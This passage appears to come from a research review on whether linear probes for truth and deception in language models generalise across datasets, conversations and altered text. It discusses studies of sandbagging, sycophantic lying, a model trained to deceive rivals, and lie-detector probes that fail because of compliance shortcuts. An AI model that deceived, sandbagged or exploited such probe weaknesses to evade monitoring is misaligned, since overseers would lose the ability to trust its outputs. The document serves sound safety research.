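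The language model's choices are more practical because they need no target labels. They closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. All these results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset.

### Separate probes for separate kinds of deception

If roleplaying and sandbagging need opposite directions, researchers can train a separate probe for each kind of deception. The scores within each dataset support this approach. Azizian and colleagues also found that a single probe trained on all seven tasks did slightly worse than seven separate ones.

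This requires labelled examples of every kind of deception that matters, and it offers little protection against a kind nobody anticipated. False alarms also add up, since five probes that each flag 1% of honest responses could together flag up to 5%. A specialised probe may have learned only the format of its dataset, as the near-perfect sandbagging scores suggest, so it needs testing on a second dataset of the same kind.

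### Does transfer follow input similarity?

Most of these studies can't answer this, because they did not measure it. Azizian and colleagues show that activations from different tasks form separate clusters, with the three factual datasets partly mixed together, but they give no similarity score for the inputs. Neither Yoo and Skapars nor the August deception experiment relates transfer to such a measure. The main results of Liu and colleagues, Dubanowska and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues don't include one, and neither does *How well do truth probes generalise?*

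Fomin measured similarity but did not test whether it predicts accuracy on each held-out dataset. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain direct requests for harmful content, and their activations are closer to each other than to those of other categories. Average accuracy was 71.1% when Fomin held out one of them and trained on everything else, including the other, but 44.6% when Fomin held out both. This is good evidence that a similar dataset in training can help. But removing the two datasets most like LLMail in type from training raised accuracy on LLMail by 9.9 points. The similarity between AdvBench and HarmBench also doesn't explain why the probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, since it is the same in both directions.

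McKenzie and colleagues compared the word distribution of each test set with that of the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training data was 0.02 for held-out synthetic texts and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the six new datasets, so the high average AUROC came from inputs that differed from the training data. Aya Redteaming had the lowest divergence of the six, at 0.82, and an AUROC of 0.90. Anthropic HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with harmful requests, had a higher divergence, 1.77, but also a higher AUROC, 0.95. Two datasets are too few to establish a trend, and Aya's labels are less reliable, with pairs of human annotators agreeing on 58% of its texts, compared with 80% for HH-RLHF.

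A proper test would correlate a matrix of input similarities with the losses $A_{jj} - A_{ij}$ from the transfer matrix. Li and Kim came close to this in their study of grammaticality, and found that surface similarity had only a small effect. To account for each dataset appearing in many pairs, one can shuffle the dataset names in one of the matrices many times and count how often the correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

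## Does a fall mean that the model has no general representation?

When a probe does worse on a new kind of input, there are three main explanations:

- The probe has the wrong direction. The model encodes the property in the same way as before, but the probe relies on a cue that only holds in its training data.
- The model encodes the property differently in the new context, so a different direction separates the classes there.
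- The information is missing, and no linear probe can separate the classes using the activations from the new context.

A probe's accuracy can fall on new inputs even if the model has a general representation, because the probe may have learned the wrong direction. The fall is evidence against a general representation if the model encodes the property differently in the new inputs. If the model's activations don't contain the information at all, that may only mean that the new inputs are too hard for the model.

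### Reference probes and joint training

Training a reference probe on the new context tests whether the information is there. Poulis and colleagues found that the reference probe did much better than the transferred one on lists of five cities, but did poorly itself on three-operation arithmetic in one prompt format.

If the reference probe does well, the next step is to train a single probe on all the contexts together and test it in each. If this joint probe does worse than the reference probes, that doesn't prove that the encodings differ. In the two-feature model, suppose that half of the training data come from a context where the context feature is reversed. The joint probe then gives that feature no weight and has an AUROC of 0.921 in both contexts. Reference probes reach 0.999 because each can use the context feature in its own context.

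Now suppose that the two contexts have nothing in common. In one, true statements average 4 higher than false ones on the first feature only, and in the other, 4 higher on the second feature only. A probe trained on one context scores 0.998 there and 0.5 in the other. The joint probe has weights $(1, 1)$, which gives

$$s = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} = 2.83, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi(2) = 0.977$$

in both contexts. This is higher than the 0.921 above, although there is no general feature at all. The joint probe has simply added up two separate signals.

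Testing on a context that was absent from the joint training distinguishes these cases. A probe that uses only the general feature still scores 0.921 there, while the sum of two separate signals scores 0.5 if the new context has a signal of its own. When a transferred probe has failed, the possible patterns are:

| Reference probe | Trained on all contexts | Trained on all but the new one | What the pattern supports |
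|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Wrong direction: the contexts share a signal that the original probe missed |
| High | High | Near 0.5 | Undecided: a general signal masked by cues in the other contexts, or a sum of separate signals |
| High | Low in at least one context | Near 0.5 or below | Different encoding: no single direction works everywhere |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 in the new context | Near 0.5 | Missing information, or information that is non-linear or at another layer or token |
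| Low | High | High | A faulty reference probe, for example one with too few training examples |

### Five types of truth and two types of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared transferred, reference and joint probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its main datasets cover five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 true and false statements for each of the first four, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

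Every probe scored above 0.95 on held-out examples of its own type, and probes transferred well among the five types. For example, AUROC was 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth. These results may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and the kind of classifier based on how well probes transferred among these same types.

The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured one answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer, and as honest if the expert had favoured the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored only about 0.55 on this dataset. Probes trained on sycophantic lying also transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional truth.

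A reference probe for sycophantic lying scored above 0.95, so the model does have information that separates lying from honest answers, though it may not be information about lying. The model agrees with the expert in both classes, and the difference is whether the expert's answer matches the one the model gave on its own. A probe could do well by detecting that the expert's suggestion was unexpected.

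The other dataset has "expectation-inverted" lies. The model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements defy the request and count as lies. Probes trained on the five types also scored about 0.55 on this dataset. A probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five types. With these labels, a probe that had learned literal truth would score near 0 on ordinary facts, because it would classify true statements as lies, while one that had learned whether a statement meets the user's expectations would score near 1. The score of 0.28 is closer to what we would expect from a probe that had learned literal truth.

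A joint probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The researchers conclude that domain-general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them. Their evidence shows that one direction can work for all these datasets. But the researchers acknowledge that the probe may be a sum of separate signals, since its training included every dataset. The probe also can't rely on literal truth alone, because that would rank the inverted statements backwards.

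### Erasing directions

The researchers looked for directions that generalize to different degrees. They trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another joint probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction had an accuracy of at least 0.85 on every dataset. After removing many shared directions (the paper gives both 14 and 22 as the number), they trained probes on one dataset at a time. These probes still worked well on their own dataset but were close to chance on most others. The activations therefore contain some signals that are useful for only one kind of truth or lie.

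In another experiment, the researchers erased one type of truth at a time and retrained the probes. They used LEACE, which makes a label impossible to predict linearly while changing the activations as little as possible. Probes for the other types still scored perfectly on their own data, so the types cannot all depend on one common direction. However, the same probe would now work on some types and fail on others. This suggests that overlapping groups of truth types share directions.

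The researchers also fitted a mathematical model of this sharing, which assigned the most capacity to groups of three to six datasets. The selective failures are better evidence than this fit, because the model simplifies considerably by treating a probe's AUROC above chance as a sum of contributions from separate subspaces.

They describe truth directions as a spectrum, with general and specific ones existing side by side. If they are right, we should expect both the poor transfer between tasks that Azizian and colleagues found and the partial success that Liu and colleagues had with varied training data.

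### Base and chat models

The overlap can also change during training. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which have only learned to predict text, probes trained on the four types other than ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other falsehoods. They add that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

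The comparison depends on how one trains the probe. For two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on large weights. The comparison is also correlational, so it can't show that the change in geometry causes sycophancy.

### Holding out the new dataset

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used the stricter form of joint training. They trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question-answering and fact-checking datasets. Then they trained probes on three of the four datasets and tested on the fourth. For six of their eight models, the AUROCs were:

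| Model | TruthfulQA, held-out questions | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the other three | Joint training, test dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Reference probes on the three other datasets scored between 0.61 and 0.96 across the eight models, so information about correctness was present in all of them. For the larger models, the original probes evidently had the wrong direction. Mistral's score rose from 0.394, which is below chance, to 0.806 without any training examples from the test dataset. A sum of unrelated signals could not have produced that increase.

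Joint training barely helped for the GPT-2 models. These models may encode correctness separately for each dataset, or they may have a general signal that is too weak to find. Cho and colleagues can't tell whether size or post-training explains the difference, because every model they tested below one billion parameters was a base model and every larger one was instruction-tuned.

On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, but refitted probes reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues describe the two directions as essentially orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. But if the directions were orthogonal in their effect on the scores, the AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.18 requires a signal that reverses between the datasets, and ordinary cosine can miss this reversal.

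### When the extra probes mislead

These diagnostics can go wrong if the labels are ambiguous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could learn to decode either one.

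In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the true bit was still perfectly decodable, though possibly only as a copy of the text in the prompt. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu then gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. One fixed probe, trained with another wording, scored at least 0.875 on rival trials for all 14 wordings tested. New probes, each trained on ally trials with one of the 14 wordings, scored anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. Taken alone, the lowest of these scores would suggest that some wordings had reversed the model's encoding. For one wording, both the new and the fixed probe classified held-out ally trials perfectly,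 but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

A difference between retrained probes can therefore come from the probes rather than the model. This could also affect the comparison of base and chat models, which uses a separate probe for each. But a fixed probe isn't always better. One trained on bits stated in the prompt scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while a retrained probe reached 1.000.

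### Retraining on altered text

Haller and colleagues altered texts and trained a new probe for every alteration. Their results suggest that information is missing from the models' representations of the altered text. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets of facts and exam questions. The alterations were one to five random character edits, stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, inverted word order, negation, and machine translation into French and Spanish.

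AUROC was measured for a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), a method that prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell for all three methods as perplexity rose. It also fell on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

Translation didn't fit the trend, because it hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUROC sharply. Negation didn't harm the probes, but it lowered the AUROC of P(True) without raising perplexity. Distance from the pretraining data, as measured by perplexity, therefore doesn't fully explain the decline.

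Haller and colleagues take the decline as evidence of brittle knowledge, but many typos can also destroy information in the text. "The city of Lima is in Peru" has 27 characters, eight of them in the two names. If each typo changes a random character, five typos have an 83% chance of changing at least one name. A reader who sees "The city of Lira is in Peru" can't be sure which fact the sentence is about. Researchers could separate brittle knowledge from unreadable text by testing whether people still recognise the intended statement, or by restricting the typos to words like "city".

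The choice of layer may also matter. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for each model and probe using the original text, then kept it for the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to interpret misspelled words, the information could appear in a later layer than the one probed. Inverting the word order also changes the last word, and the probes use only the final token's activation.

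### Slopes below −1

To compare models, Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to AUROC against perplexity and reported its "standardized slope". The usual standardised slope of a regression with one predictor is

$$\beta = b\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)} = r,$$

where $b$ is the ordinary slope, $x$ is perplexity and $y$ is AUROC. It equals the correlation $r$, so it can't be lower than −1. Yet the reported slopes go down to −5.30, for Llama 3.1 70B on the exam benchmark MMLU. They can't be standardised in the usual sense.

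The paper also excludes the smallest Llama model from one comparison because a low starting AUROC would make its slope less negative. This would be true of an unstandardised slope, but not of a correlation. The slopes may be percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity, or the standardisation may have used standard deviations pooled over several models.

Either way, the slopes would depend on how far perplexity moves. Suppose noise doubles perplexity from 5 to 10 in one topic and from 20 to 40 in another, and AUROC falls by 10 points in both. The slopes are then −2 and −0.5 points per unit. This may be why professional medicine, with an average perplexity of 5.0, has a slope of −2.25, while electrical engineering, at 19.3, has one of −0.20. Electrical engineering also started from an AUROC of only 0.64, so its AUROC had less room to fall.

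The finding that the largest Llama model is the least robust is doubtful for the same reason, because larger models usually have lower perplexity. But the perplexity scale can't explain everything. On MMLU, the 70B model's slope was −5.30 for the neural-network probe and only −0.92 for P(True), although the perplexities were the same for both. In the 8B model, the slopes were −1.76 and −1.95. Unless P(True) started from a much lower AUROC in the 70B model, that model could apparently still use information that the probe no longer detected, which would be a failure of the probe rather than of the model's knowledge.

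Some of the apparent robustness is also questionable. The linear probe's slope for Gemma-3-4B was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. A probe that had failed to train and stayed at chance would give this result. These problems make the rankings of models and topics unreliable, but the decline in AUROC remains.

### Reversals during a conversation

An encoding can change even when the statement being tested stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, using the activation at the answer. When they inserted a short exchange about "opposite day", in which the model gave wrong answers on request, the probes scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

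A probe that tracked the expected answer instead of the factual one would behave like this. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, with labels based on the facts. They then placed two longer conversations before the test questions. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model made increasingly strange claims about chakras and eventually called itself a god.

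After both conversations, the new probe still scored factual answers higher on general science questions, but it scored non-factual answers higher on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

Further tests suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the subject. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores for questions about consciousness switched back and forth with the side being argued. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects. The reversals also appeared in the 12B version of Gemma 3, but they were barely present in the 4B version.

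Lampinen and colleagues interpret this reversal as a change in how the model represents information while it plays a role. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned the wrong direction. The opposite-day training examples separate truth from the expected answer after one particular prompt, but the probe may still rely on the expected answer elsewhere. A reference probe trained on topic questions within the conversation, and a joint probe trained on many conversations, would help distinguish these explanations. The study covers only a few conversations, so it's unclear how common such reversals are.

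Similarity measured using only the question and answer would be the same before and after the conversation, so the compared text has to include the preceding context.

### Shortcuts that all the datasets share

Conversely, good transfer does not establish that the model has a general representation. Different datasets can share a shortcut, and a probe that relies on it may do well on all of them, even when they differ greatly in topic or wording. Testing on a held-out dataset won't reveal this if that dataset contains the same shortcut.

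von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in eight existing probes. They had three language models answer questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probes had to separate the assistant's true answers from the character's false ones. In this dataset, though, the system prompt alone gives away the label, since only the false answers follow a prompt to play a character.

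To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer disobeys an instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For example, the instruction asks for square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" for 7 + 6. Some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Probe's training data | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
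|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-played scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Pairs of honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes all ranked correct answers below wrong ones when the correct answers broke an instruction, though they would look like reasonably general lie detectors from the first column of scores alone. In ordinary data, honest answers usually do what the prompt asks, so a probe that detects compliance can appear to detect truth across many topics.

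Compliance doesn't explain every result. The probe trained on pairs of replies scored 0.032 on the bracket test but 0.901 after the character prompt, even though true answers go against the instructions in both. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may produce different signals.

For the last probe, which is their own, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. They labelled both possible answers by factual correctness, so the probe could no longer use compliance. They note that its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that shortcut. Its score of 0.976 after the character prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the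 bracket test and on two tests for other shortcuts, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

Surface similarity wouldn't reveal a shortcut like compliance, because compliance depends on how a response relates to an instruction rather than on particular words. To find such a shortcut, a researcher has to guess what it might be and build test cases where it conflicts with the property the probe is meant to decode. Li and Kim did this when they trained probes on data that reversed the usual relation between grammaticality and probability.

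### What causal tests add

All the evidence so far is about what a probe can decode, but a model may contain information that it doesn't use. Causal tests examine use by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's output. The most common kind is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. If a direction found in one context changes answers in a second context about as much as the direction found in the second context does, this is good evidence that the model uses something common to both.

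*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) studied how language models track a character's false belief. Like a false belief, an outdated photograph or the state of a computer program can differ from reality. Steering with directions from these other domains changed answers about beliefs 75% to 111% as much as steering with the direction from belief tasks.

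For truth, the evidence is less favourable to a general direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 increases the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 5%. The effects were larger when the model already gave the correct answer the higher probability, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence.

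The researchers note that their questions test factual knowledge, which suits the factual directions, while the general direction also includes variation related to sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm. The result therefore fits the suspicion that the joint probe combined several specific directions, but it doesn't show that models never use a general truth direction.

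Jayabahu found a similar mismatch between decoding and control. In the model trained to deceive rivals, the direction from the probe with a perfect AUROC made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model that was instructed, but not trained, to deceive, the ally-trained direction influenced answers much more than the one trained on both roles, although it was far worse at decoding the true bit.

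Cho and colleagues compared three causal methods and argue that each supports a different conclusion. Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe direction moved its error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions had almost no effect, which shows that the direction influences the output. Erasing the direction reduced probes to chance. This shows that linear probes depended on the direction, but not that the model does, because the outcome measured was the probe's score. The third method, distributed alignment search, looks for a small set of dimensions where swapping values between a correct and an incorrect example reverses the predicted correctness. In each of five models, the best results came from five or fewer dimensions.

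All of these interventions stayed within a single dataset, so they can't show that the same direction would have the same effect in another context. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma 3 with a direction that made it more likely to answer "yes" when there was no preceding conversation. The direction had a similar effect after the conversation about consciousness, but it made the model more likely to answer "no" after the one about chakras.
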